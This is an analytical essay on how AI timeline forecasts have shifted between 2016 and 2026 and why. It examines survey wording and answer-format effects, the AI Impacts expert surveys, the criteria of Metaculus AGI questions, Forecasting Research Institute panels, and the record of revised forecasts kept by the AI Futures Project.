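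AI Impacts also varied how respondents expressed their forecasts for the same milestone. In the "fixed-probabilities" version, they wrote how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the "fixed-years" version, they gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and, for HLMI, 40 years. Someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of being feasible within 20 years should answer "20 years" to the 50% question in the first version and "50%" to the 20-year question in the second.

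In 2023, Grace and colleagues assigned half of the respondents to give years and half to give probabilities. For HLMI, the 875 people who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while the 837 who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. If the survey had used only one version of the question, its headline date would have been 2040 or 2057 instead of 2047.

The effect has appeared, in the same direction, in every survey that tested it:

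| Survey | Effect of asking for years instead of probabilities |
|---|---|
| 2016, AI Impacts | Earlier dates |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 57% shorter timelines |
| 2022, AI Impacts | Earlier dates |
| 2023, AI Impacts | 17 years to HLMI instead of 34, or 50% shorter |

The 2019 figure comes from a regression that also accounts for respondents' backgrounds, so it isn't calculated quite the same way as the 2023 figure. The two are still close, although the surveys were four years apart and defined HLMI differently.

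Nobody knows which version gives more accurate forecasts. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier forecasting research and averaged the two. That is a reasonable compromise, but the published date then partly reflects how many people answered each version.

Question format also affects comparisons between surveys by different teams. Müller and Bostrom's respondents put HLMI at 2040, but they were asked only for years, which produces earlier dates than asking for probabilities. The 2016 AI Impacts figure of 2061 combines answers to both versions. The two surveys also defined HLMI differently, so there are two reasons to expect a later date from the later survey even if researchers' views of AI had stayed the same. The format is part of the forecasting method, so its effect does not count as a change in definition.

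### Percentages or odds

The largest known effect of answer format comes from a question about human extinction, not timelines. For *Forecasting Existential Risks*, their 2023 report on a long-run forecasting tournament, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction. The median answer was about 750,000 times lower when people answered in the form "1 in X" than when they gave a percentage.

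Grace and colleagues describe the difference as nearly six orders of magnitude. They note that the people who gave the lower estimates had seen example odds of improbable events. These examples may account for some of the effect. They add that AI researchers may be less easily swayed because of their quantitative training.

The answer format is unlikely to have this large an effect on a median date. People rarely give percentages below 1%, but the odds format makes it natural to write one in ten million. This difference disappears near 50%, where "50%" and "1 in 2" are equally easy to write. The format could matter more for the chance that AGI arrives within a year or two, which some forecasters consider tiny.

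AI Impacts' own experiments on extinction risk found much smaller effects. In 2023, 1,321 respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another 661 gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Naming a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine, as naming occupations may do for obstacles to automation.

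Other changes in wording have little visible effect. When AI Impacts added research on bias to its list of examples of AI safety research, respondents' views on how much priority safety research deserved hardly changed.

### From a wording effect to a change over time

The experiments show that changing the wording of a question can move the forecast date for nearly the same milestone by more than half a century, even when AI and respondents' knowledge of it are unchanged. They do not show that wording caused any forecast to change from one year to the next. If two surveys use the same wording and it affects the answers equally both times, the effect cancels out when the surveys are compared. The effect of answer format cancels out in the same way if every survey mixes the two formats equally. In 2023, even the format that produces later dates gave a wait of 34 years for HLMI, shorter than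 the 37 years that Grace and colleagues report for both formats combined in 2022.

Joining answers to differently worded questions into one series can create an apparent change in forecasts. An experiment can help correct the series, but the correction needs care because the effect of wording varies over time. The gap between HLMI and FAOL was 104 years in 2022 and 56 years in 2024. Proportionally, however, the gap grew, with the wait for FAOL rising from 2.7 times the wait for HLMI in 2016 to about four times in 2024. A correction measured in one year could therefore be wrong by decades in another.

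Random assignment within a single survey also cannot detect silent reinterpretation, because both groups answer at the same time. Suppose many respondents in 2022 took FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers, and fewer read it that way in 2023, after a year of public debate about what AI can do. The date for FAOL would have moved earlier and the gap between FAOL and HLMI would have narrowed, even if nobody had changed their mind about the technology. The gap did narrow, from 104 years to 69, but it would also have narrowed if respondents had read both questions as before and expected faster progress.

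## Surveys repeated over time

Repeating an identical question a few years later removes the wording effect from the comparison. The definition stays at D0 while information changes from I0 to I1, so the change in the answers is *m*(D0, I1) − *m*(D0, I0), the technical shift. This interpretation holds only if the two sets of respondents are alike and take the words to mean the same thing. Researchers can partly check the first condition by comparing who answered, but they cannot tell from the forecast dates alone whether people have started to read the question differently.

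A milestone can change between surveys even if its wording stays the same and everyone reads it literally. HLMI requires machines to beat "human workers", but doesn't specify the year. As workers get better tools, including AI, they become harder to beat, so a person answering in 2024 may be forecasting a harder milestone than a person who answered in 2016. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their 2019 survey by comparing machines with the median person paid to do a task in 2019. For one milestone, winning a hacking contest, they also specified that the human team must not make substantial use of AI tools. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise ties its definition of AGI to how professionals performed in 2025. The AI Impacts surveys, however, ask about proving theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today", and "today" means a different year in each survey.

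### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts has the longest series of this kind. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says that almost all the questions that year were identical to those of 2016, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the 2023 survey in nearly the same words. Grace and colleagues mention only minor edits between 2016 and 2022, to keep some task descriptions accurate. Each wait in the table is the 50% date minus the survey year.

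| Survey | Where respondents had published | Respondents | HLMI, 50% date (wait) | FAOL, 50% date (wait) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Two conferences | 352 | 2061 (45 years) | 2136 (120 years) |
| June–August 2022 | The same two | 738 | 2060 (38 years) | 2164 (142 years) |
| October 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 2047 (24 years) | 2116 (93 years) |
| December 2024 | The same six | 1,580 | 2042 (18 years) | 2098 (74 years) |

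The forecast dates from the 2024 survey come from Portfolio's news report. AI Impacts' own report on the survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which is consistent with the shift to earlier dates. AI Impacts collected the answers 21 months before publishing the report, so the series does not yet show how researchers reacted to the models of 2025 and 2026.

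Differences of a year or two in this table mean little. The first article on the 2016 survey put FAOL in 2138, while Grace and colleagues now give 2136. AI Impacts first reported the HLMI date from the 2022 survey as 2059, which Portfolio still uses. Small changes to the code and data cleaning then moved it to 2060. The HLMI date changed by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which is no more than that correction.

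### The jump between 2022 and 2023

The 2022 and 2023 surveys were only fourteen months apart. Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test to check whether chance could explain the earlier dates in 2023. The test compares two averages after removing the most extreme answers, so that a few very long forecasts cannot determine the result. It gave *p* = .0001 for HLMI and *p* = .0052 for FAOL. If researchers' views had been the same in both years, a difference at least as large as the one for FAOL would appear in only about five of every thousand pairs of samples.

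The researchers ran the test only on people who had given years for fixed probabilities, roughly half of each sample. The test also compares individual answers, whereas the published dates come from averaged curves. The result is therefore good evidence that the answers moved earlier, but it does not confirm that the forecast date for FAOL moved by 48 years rather than 20 or 80.

A difference that isn't due to chance can still come from surveying different people. But 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at one of the two conferences that the 2022 survey covered, and Grace and colleagues found that this group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. A similar share of invited people took part each year (17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023), and most groups the researchers analyzed responded at similar rates. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human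 AI, so people with a cause to promote are unlikely to have dominated the answers. Less reassuringly, 95% of respondents finished the survey in 2023, compared with 73% in 2022.

A change in where respondents come from also can't fully explain the 13-year shift, at least on the 2023 figures. That year, people with first degrees from Asia put HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else did, so the shift would have been at most 11 years even if nobody in the 2022 sample had studied in Asia and everybody in the 2023 sample had. In 2016 the gap between Asia and North America was 44 years. With a gap that wide, the shift could be explained if about 30 percent of the sample had moved from the North American group to the Asian one, but nothing suggests that the sample changed that much in fourteen months.

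Portfolio reports that only 10% of the 19,874 addresses invited to the 2024 survey produced a reply, and that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the survey's HLMI date is too late, and the true shift since 2016 is larger than the table shows.

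That leaves two main explanations for the 2023 jump: respondents changed their beliefs, or they read the questions differently. Grace and colleagues collected some direct evidence on beliefs by asking respondents whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it. The share answering "the second half" was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. If researchers had moved their dates because they saw their own fields speed up, the share would probably have risen more in 2023. This evidence is weak, though, because the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, and a robotics researcher impressed by ChatGPT could forecast HLMI sooner without having seen any acceleration in robotics.

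### Agreement across definitions

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates moved earlier for HLMI, for FAOL, for all four individual occupations in the survey and for 21 of the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both years. This suggests that changed definitions were not the only cause, since a looser reading of "every task" would not explain why the dates for surgeons and for folding laundry also moved.

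The argument is sound if respondents reinterpret one term at a time, but much weaker if their reading of every question shifts at once. A researcher who has used a chatbot for a year may now count a task as done when a machine usually does it well, whereas before they would have required the machine to be as reliable as a professional. Applying this looser standard to the whole questionnaire would bring every date forward, even if the researcher still expected the same machines in the same years.

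The agreement between questions is also less independent than their number suggests. The respondents who dated FAOL had just dated the four occupations, so those five shifts are close to a single observation. The HLMI answers came from a separate group. The 32 tasks split 21 to 11, and 32 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time. The tasks are not independent either, since each respondent dated four of them and the same news about AI affects forecasts for many at once.

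The tasks are still useful because they are less open to reinterpretation than HLMI. It is fairly clear what counts as assembling a LEGO set from the instructions or beating professional testers at every Atari game. On average, the 50% date for the 32 tasks moved one year earlier. Some of the 11 tasks that moved later may have had dates that could hardly move earlier, since Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 in the survey, whether or not they thought AI could already do it. Someone who answers "two years" for such a task in both surveys has moved its date later by more than a year, because the surveys were more than a year apart.

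The shifts of 1 year for tasks, 13 for HLMI and 48 for FAOL could have one cause, because they are similar as proportions of the wait. The waits for HLMI and FAOL both fell by just over a third. The date for the average task moved one year earlier while fourteen months passed, so the wait fell by just over two years. That is also about a third if the average task was some six years away in 2022, which is plausible, since the 2023 respondents put all but six of 39 tasks within ten years. The 10% date for HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027, but this fits reasonably well because the wait fell from seven years to four.

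A single change of belief, that AI will need about a third less time than previously thought, would explain all of these shifts. A looser reading of the milestones would explain them only if it shortened the forecasts for laundry, surgery and all occupations together by the same proportion, which seems less likely. This favours a technical explanation for much of the 2023 jump, although the six-year figure is a guess. Because the shifts are proportional, no single number of years describes how far the forecasts moved.

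In other periods, forecasts under different definitions did not move together. Between 2016 and 2022 the date for HLMI barely changed, while the date for FAOL moved 28 years later. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had moved later. Three of the four occupations (surgeon, truck driver and retail salesperson) also had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, while AI researcher had earlier ones. Even for FAOL alone, the 2023 survey gave an earlier 50% date than the 2016 survey but a later 10% date. The 2016 and 2022 groups for FAOL were small, so chance may explain some of these differences. But if the agreement between definitions in 2023 proves a technical shift, then by the same reasoning the earlier disagreement leaves the direction of any previous shift unclear.

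Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey also shows forecasts for specific and general milestones moving separately. They asked when each task would be "achieved and made public", a stricter test than the 2016 wording, under which a task only had to be feasible for a leading lab within a year. Although the stricter test should have made the dates later, 13 of 18 tasks moved earlier, and the date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. The wording change therefore cannot have caused the earlier dates. But Zhang and colleagues go too far in saying that this makes it certain that researchers' beliefs changed, because the two samples contained different people, each task had fewer than 40 forecasts on average, and one of their two overall tests found no significant difference.

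The general forecast barely changed between the two surveys. The forecast for HLMI was 2058 when the 2016 answers were reanalyzed with the later survey's method, and 2060 among the researchers newly contacted in 2019. The 2019 definition was easier to meet, which should have made the date earlier, so the stability that Zhang and colleagues report suggests that beliefs about AI, if they changed at all, moved toward later dates. However, the 2019 question also omitted the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted, which could have pushed the answers later and hidden some of the effect of the easier definition.

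Each researcher's dates for the specific tasks had no significant correlation with their date for human-level AI. An earlier date for a bestselling novel or a mathematics contest is therefore poor evidence that the researchers have also moved their date for human-level AI.

### The same people asked again

Researchers can remove the effect of changing respondents by surveying the same people again. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to a usable forecast from the earlier survey. These 49 people got the 2016 question word for word, while the newly contacted researchers answered a question about an easier milestone. The paper uses "HLMI" for both definitions, so the returning respondents' answers are easy to mistake for forecasts of the easier milestone.

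The matched panel's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, and the wait until that date grew from 46 years to 57. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant change between the two sets of forecasts overall. When they analyzed the two answer formats separately, they found a significant change among people who gave probabilities for fixed years (*p* = 0.03) and almost no change among people who gave years for fixed probabilities (*p* = 0.86).

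With 49 people, a test can easily miss a real change of a decade, so the non-significant result leaves the direction of change uncertain and doesn't show that views were stable. It does count against the claim that these researchers had moved strongly toward earlier dates by 2019. It doesn't bear on the 2023 jump, which came after ChatGPT. The panel may also differ from the full 2016 sample, because 14% of those who replied had first degrees from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't, and researchers from Asia had given much earlier dates.

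The Forecasting Research Institute has a larger and more recent matched panel. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, it asked panelists how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10. Each panelist assigned probabilities to the levels, which give an expected level for that person.

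Among the 264 experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) who answered both times, the mean expected level rose:

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public, for comparison | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. Most people (74%) stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The shift is easier to see in the level each person considered most likely. The share of experts choosing "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice had changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century" by 2026.

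This design excludes several of the causes that complicate the AI Impacts series. The respondents, wording and target year stayed the same, and the institute asked for probabilities over a fixed outcome, so the passing of time alone should not make the average drift as it can with a median date. The remaining explanations for a change are news about AI and a different understanding of the scale. Respondents' understanding of the scale could easily change because its levels are comparisons with historical technologies, and people can change their minds about how much electricity mattered, or about how much of a comparable effect would have to be visible by 2040.

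The answers also concern social impact rather than capability. A panelist could raise their forecast because they expect companies to adopt AI faster, without expecting better AI. Levels on this scale cannot be converted to years, so the rise of 0.20 cannot be compared with the 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast.

### The constant-distance pattern

The "moving horizon" in older AI predictions has long been a reason to distrust all such dates. Armstrong and Sotala found that the predicted dates tended to cluster 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Forecasters may have chosen these dates out of habit, or because they wanted a year close enough to be interesting but distant enough to avoid embarrassment, rather than because of evidence about AI.

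Their dataset was small, and collections of past predictions are hard to analyze anyway. Zhang and colleagues cite a count by AI Impacts of around 1,300 public predictions up to 2018, "of varying levels of quality", which range from individual statements to large surveys. People who make public predictions also usually choose their own milestone. One forecaster may say "twenty years" about a machine that passes for human in conversation, and another may say it about a machine that can do any job. Predictions could cluster around twenty years because people prefer to talk about whichever milestone they think is about that far away.

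Comparing different published surveys has the same problem, because their definitions of human-level AI vary. Zhang and colleagues identified 19 surveys on its timing, the first published in 1972. Most of the aggregate dates fell between 2035 and 2050, but in surveys from 2016 onwards most fell between 2040 and 2070. If the surveys are treated as one series, human-level AI appears to be getting further away. But the AI Impacts question, which kept the same definition, produced almost the same date in 2016 and 2022, so at least some of the apparent delay could come from later surveys using harder milestones.

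Even with the question held fixed, the forecast wait has changed. The wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38, 24 and then 18 years in 2024. If respondents had habitually given the same wait, it would have stayed at 45 years, and if they had kept the same arrival date, it would have fallen by about eight years rather than 27. The wait for FAOL rose from 120 years to 142 and then fell to 74, so it wasn't constant either.

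However, the two most recent waits for HLMI fall within the range of 15 to 25 years. If a survey in 2028 again finds a wait of about 18 years, the date will have slipped to 2046, and the old pattern may have reappeared in a series where changed wording cannot be the cause. Respondents might be repeating a comfortable number, but they might also have seen slower progress than they expected, or they might by then be comparing machines with workers who use much better AI.

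## Forecasting questions with fixed criteria or a later vote

Survey respondents decide for themselves what "every task" covers. Forecasting platforms leave less room for interpretation because they eventually have to rule on whether the event happened and score the forecasts. Metaculus attaches a list of tests to each of its two AGI questions, which should keep the milestone fixed. But Metaculus has reworded both questions, and some forecasters may be answering the title instead of the tests.

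### The two sets of tests

The easier question is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which a Metaculus user named Anthony opened in January 2020. It was originally about AGI, with no "weakly", as an early copy shows (Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*). The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed in August of that year. Each has four tests:

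| | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Questions | 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average across a large set of questions from many fields |
| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark, counting only the first attempt |
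| Game or robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from instructions |
| Who can do it | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some humans |

Both questions also require a single "unified" system, which rules out a bundle of specialised programs. For example, the system must be able to explain its reasoning on a test problem, or describe its progress while it plays the game or builds the car.

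The harder milestone could be reached before the weaker one. A system could build the car and pass the two-hour conversation, meeting the harder definition, but fail the weaker one because its training data included hundreds of SAT exams.

A developer can settle either question with a demonstration or a "confident credible statement" that its system qualifies. If people dispute a claim about the weaker question, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. A committee of the same kind can also settle the harder question directly. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the successful system, even if the ruling comes much later.

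Metaculus has made the harder question slightly easier. The older version, copied in *When will the first general AI system be devised* on the play-money prediction market Manifold, requires at least 75% in every subject of the question set as well as a 90% average. The Metaculus wording from February and March 2026, which the reference site Longterm Wiki stored under *Metaculus Question* and *Metaculus AGI Question*, requires only the average. A model that averaged 92% but scored 60% in one subject would fail the older requirement and meet the newer one.

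Any system that passes the older version also passes the newer one, so this edit cannot have made a coherent forecaster's date later. It probably didn't make the date much earlier either, since building the car looks like a bigger obstacle than one weak subject.

Metaculus also shortened the range of dates that forecasters could choose from. In February 2025 the range ran to 2199, and a year later it ended in 2079. This should barely affect the median, because someone who expects the milestone in 2120 can still put their probability beyond the end of the range. It would affect a mean much more. The expected year on Manifold's copy, 2036, is a mean, so it isn't comparable with the Metaculus median.

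### The dates since 2020

The weaker question's median was 2050 in early 2020. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median later moved to October 2042, and then to January 2026 within about a year. The number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747 over the whole period, so some of the movement may have come from new forecasters joining rather than existing ones changing their minds.

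Copies from 2025 and 2026 give these medians:

| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
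| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The newest medians are almost a year earlier than July's for the weaker question and almost two years earlier for the harder one. The spread remains wide. In late October 2026, Metaculus gave the harder question a 25% chance of resolving by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036.

For the weaker question, the 25% date was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated their answers. Others may think a system already in public use will turn out to qualify, which would put the official date in the past.

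### Later dates while AI improved

Between the end of August 2025 and late July 2026, the median forecast date for the weaker question moved 16 months further into the future. AI was improving quickly at the time, with time horizons doubling about every four months by the AI Futures Project's estimates.

Eleven of those 16 months could be the median moving later simply because time passed without the milestone, which would leave about five months to explain. The weaker question's median stayed 20 to 25 months away from July 2025 to July 2026, much as older AI predictions kept the expected wait constant.

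One explanation is that the remaining obstacles have little to do with how capable AI is. Nobody stages the Turing test that the weaker question requires. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest, and a separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, resolved as "Ambiguous". Any test of the same type would satisfy the weaker question, but someone would have to organise it.

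AI companies also train their chatbots in ways that would help the judges identify them. A judge could ask how to make a chemical weapon, and a polite refusal would reveal the machine. A more capable chatbot would refuse just as reliably, so to pass the test, the company would have to build a version that pretends to be human.

The harder question has the same weakness, as does the adversarial Turing test that Samotsvety used for its forecasts. A commenter on those forecasts pointed out that judges might find ways to recognise an AI long after it had transformed the economy. The commenter added that an AI could also pass the test but have little economic effect because of regulation or high running costs.

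The limit on SAT exams may even count against newer models. Companies train them on huge amounts of text and rarely disclose exactly what it includes, so an outsider can hardly check whether a model has seen fewer than ten exams. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, one trader bet that all current language models had SAT questions in their training data, and that nobody would bother to remove them just to meet Metaculus's criteria. If that's right, a model can become much better at mathematics without becoming any more likely to qualify. Another trader noted that the market's creator would go by expert consensus instead of the strict criteria, so traders there were betting on a different event from the one in Metaculus's question.

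These obstacles existed from the start, so they explain a later median only if forecasters began to take them more seriously. That could easily happen as capable models kept appearing and nobody ran the test. The two-way split would count such a shift as technical because the definition stayed the same, even though the shift would reflect beliefs about whether anyone will run the test rather than about the pace of AI.

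Forecasters may instead have become less optimistic about AI. According to a Longterm Wiki summary of a podcast recorded in January 2026, timelines shortened in early 2025, after new reasoning models impressed researchers, and lengthened again in the second half of the year. The summary gives technical reasons for the later change, including the inefficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and the difficulty of building models that keep learning after training.

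Comparing the two questions helps separate these explanations. From August to November 2025, the median moved seven months later for the weaker question and eleven months later for the harder one. This fits a general loss of optimism about AI.

From November 2025 to July 2026, the median wait for the harder milestone fell by about 18%, from 7.6 years to 6.2, while the median wait for the weaker one rose slightly, from 24 months to 25. If forecasters had come to expect faster progress and shortened both waits by 18%, the weaker question's median would have been around March 2028. It was five months later, which suggests that something specific to that question delayed it, such as the missing Turing test. The evidence is thin, though, because different people answer the two questions, and Metaculus may have relaxed the harder question's criteria during the same months.

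Both waits then fell sharply between July and October 2026, to ten months for the weaker milestone and four years for the harder one. The relaxed criteria were already in place by February, so they don't explain the drop. A shared belief that AI was advancing faster is a simpler explanation than anything about the individual tests.

### Forecasting the title instead of the tests

Some critics suspect that many forecasters answer from their own idea of AGI without considering the tests. They argue that the weaker question's median of about 2027, then some three years away, made no sense if forecasters took the SAT limit and the Turing test literally. Defenders reply that experienced Metaculus users are used to checking how a question's wording departs from its intent. Metaculus also rewards this by scoring forecasts against the written criteria, though that incentive may have little effect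 here because the weaker question can stay open until 2200.

Forecasters who base their answers on the question's title could predict a date that is too early or too late. Someone who thinks of AGI as an AI that can replace most office workers may give a late date, although the tests consist of short tasks that a much less capable system could complete. Someone who thinks current chatbots are nearly AGI may give an early date and overlook that nobody is planning a test.

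Metaculus users can also propose and vote on "key factors" that would affect the date. None of the eight factors displayed for the harder question in March 2026 mentions a Turing test, a robot or a programming benchmark. The one with the most votes, 84, is a Chinese war with Taiwan, and others concern regulation and funding. This suggests that voters were thinking about AI progress in general, but they may still have read the tests carefully, since a war could also delay a robot that builds model cars.

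A third Metaculus question covers the number of months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In October 2025, the median was 32.8 months. Adding this to the median date for weak AGI gives July 2030 for superintelligence, three years before the median date for the first general AI system. A year later, the same calculation gives January 2030, still ten months before the median date for general AI.

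Medians from separate questions don't strictly add up, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question by October 2026, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. A superintelligent AI could also conceivably exist before anyone had it assemble a model Ferrari. Still, a three-year gap in that direction is hard to explain if most forecasters had the same written tests in mind.

Metaculus could settle much of the dispute by asking for a forecast on each test separately. A system meets the whole definition only when it passes the last remaining test, so a forecaster's median for the definition should be no earlier than their latest median for a single test. If *P*ᵢ is the chance that a system will have passed test *i* by some date, and there are *n* tests, the chance that it will have passed all of them must satisfy:

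1 − [(1 − *P*₁) + … + (1 − *P*ₙ)] ≤ *P*(all) ≤ the smallest *P*ᵢ

Suppose a forecaster gives the pronoun puzzles a 97% chance of being passed by the end of 2028, the SAT test 70%, the Atari game 90% and the Turing test 75%. The chances of failure add up to 68%, so the chance of passing all four is at least 32%, and it can't be higher than the 70% for the SAT test. If the same forecaster gives the weaker question 80%, that answer isn't a forecast of whether its tests will be passed. An answer below 32% would be less conclusive evidence of a mismatch, because a single system must pass all four tests and the "unified" requirement could lower the chance further.

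Metaculus could measure the effect of the title directly by showing the same four tests to two random groups, with "AGI" in one title and "a system that passes four tests" in the other. It has already done something similar by adding "weakly" to the title of its first question. If the median jumped when that title changed but the tests didn't, and AI news from the same weeks doesn't explain the jump, some forecasters were responding to the title rather than the tests.

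Metaculus could also ask forecasters what would happen if a university held a suitable Turing test next month with the best available system. Their answers would show how much of the remaining wait they attribute to AI's limitations and how much to the lack of a test.

### The same tests, a different panel

Forecasters can still disagree by decades when they consider the same tests. In 2022, the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk gave a 25% chance that a system would meet the definition in Metaculus's harder question by 2048. Commenters on *The case for AGI by 2030* put the superforecasters' median at 2081. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance by October 2028, two decades earlier than the superforecasters' 2048 date.

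The two forecasts use the same definition apart from a small edit to the question set, so the definition can explain little of that gap. The forecasts are three years apart, and ChatGPT came out in between, so the gap reflects new information as well as a different panel. A fair comparison would use the Metaculus forecast from the same months of 2022, or a new forecast from the same superforecasters.

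One of those commenters considers the superforecasters' answer weak evidence. The commenter says that the tournament's forecasts of computing power were badly wrong and that the superforecasters did not seem to know much about AI. They had also earned their reputation on short-term political questions, and that skill may not carry over to forecasting a new technology decades ahead. These objections suggest that the superforecasters misjudged AI, so the dispute is about the technology rather than how the milestone is defined.

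### A milestone that a panel will vote on

Even a careful forecast of the Metaculus tests may not be a forecast of AGI, because a system might pass them and still fall short. Manifold's market on this possibility, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, stood at 76% for "too weak", though with only seven traders. Its creator will settle it by deciding whether they feel comfortable calling the successful system AGI.

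The Forecasting Research Institute also relies on people's later judgement for its AGI question of April and May 2026, but it gives them written criteria and asks a whole panel. The event occurs if, before 2100, more than 50% of its panelists agree that a commercial system meets the institute's definition of AGI, which sets a 90th-percentile standard in every mainly non-physical occupation and a limit on cost.

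The institute fixes the human standard at 2025 performance, but Metaculus's SAT test compares the system with "the corresponding year's human students", so that standard can change from year to year.

The median superforecaster gave the same 80% chance of agreement before 2100 as the median expert, but a slightly earlier conditional date, 2047 instead of 2050. The 2047 date is for office work at a professional standard and assumes that agreement comes before 2100, whereas the 2081 date from the 2022 tournament is for a system with robotic skills. The 34-year difference therefore doesn't show that superforecasters now expect AGI that much sooner.

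The definition in the institute's footnote sets a higher human standard, top human performance, but is easier to meet in other ways because it has no cost limit and does not require success in every occupation. An expensive system that beat the best humans at most office work but was useless in a few professions would meet the footnote's definition but not the main text's. The footnote also omits the vote. Panelists presumably read the definition in the main text, since it gives exact thresholds, so readers who rely on the footnote will think the 2050 date is for a different event.

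A later vote avoids some problems of fixed tests. Nobody has to stage a Turing test, and panelists can disregard a technicality such as ten SAT exams in the training data. But the meaning of the milestone can drift even though the criteria stay the same. Nobody will run a controlled comparison with every profession, so panelists will have to judge from impressions, reports and their own work. By 2045 they will also have to remember, or look up, how well a good accountant worked in 2025. Panelists used to powerful AI may apply a stricter standard than the one in the criteria, and those impressed by a famous product may be too lenient.

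The result also depends on who is on the panel. Suppose 52 of 100 panelists think a new system qualifies. If five of them leave before the vote and sceptics replace them, only 47 will vote yes and the milestone won't be declared, even though the AI and the criteria haven't changed. When opinion is evenly split, a few such replacements could delay the official date by years.

Panelists who answered in 2026 therefore had to forecast both AI and the votes of other people:

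*P*(agreement) = *P*(AGI) × *P*(agreement if AGI) + *P*(no AGI) × *P*(agreement if no AGI)

Here "AGI" means that a system truly meets the written criteria before 2100. A panelist might give that an 85% chance, expect the panel to recognise it 92% of the time, and see a 12% chance that the panel would mistakenly agree if no system qualified. Their forecast that the panel will agree would then be 0.85 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0.12, or 80%. Another panelist could reach the same 80% with different opinions of both AI and the panel. Dates are ambiguous in the same way. If agreement usually takes three years, a median of 2050 for the vote implies that the AI itself arrives around 2047.

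This ambiguity led to a dispute in 2025, when critics objected that the institute had presented panelists' forecasts of how the panel would later judge AI progress as probabilities of the outcomes themselves. The institute corrected its presentation. The distinction matters most when a question asks what share of the panel will choose an outcome. Someone who is certain that 30% of panelists will say AI progress was rapid, and 70% will say it was not, should answer "30%", even though they see no chance of a majority for rapid progress. The 2026 AGI question avoids this confusion by asking for the probability of a majority, so its 80% is the probability that most panelists will agree, not the probability of AGI.

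## Forecasters who publish the reasons for their revisions

Surveys and forecasting platforms rarely publish the reasoning behind their dates. A few forecasters explain in writing why they moved a date, so readers can separate the causes of a revision instead of guessing at them. The AI Futures Project has published the fullest record of these explanations. Its forecasters have revised their dates repeatedly since they published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and have changed their main milestone twice.

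### Daniel Kokotajlo's AGI dates since 2018

In January 2026 the group published a history of Kokotajlo's median date for AGI. The median falls from 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in December 2022, then rises to December 2030. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* also gives the statement behind each entry. These statements concern several different events, so the history joins separate forecasts into one series.

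| Date of forecast | Entry | What Kokotajlo had forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 30% chance of human-machine intelligence parity by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 40% chance of HLMI by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | About a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030 |
| August 2021 and early 2022 | 2029 | Median of his "AI timelines", with no milestone named |
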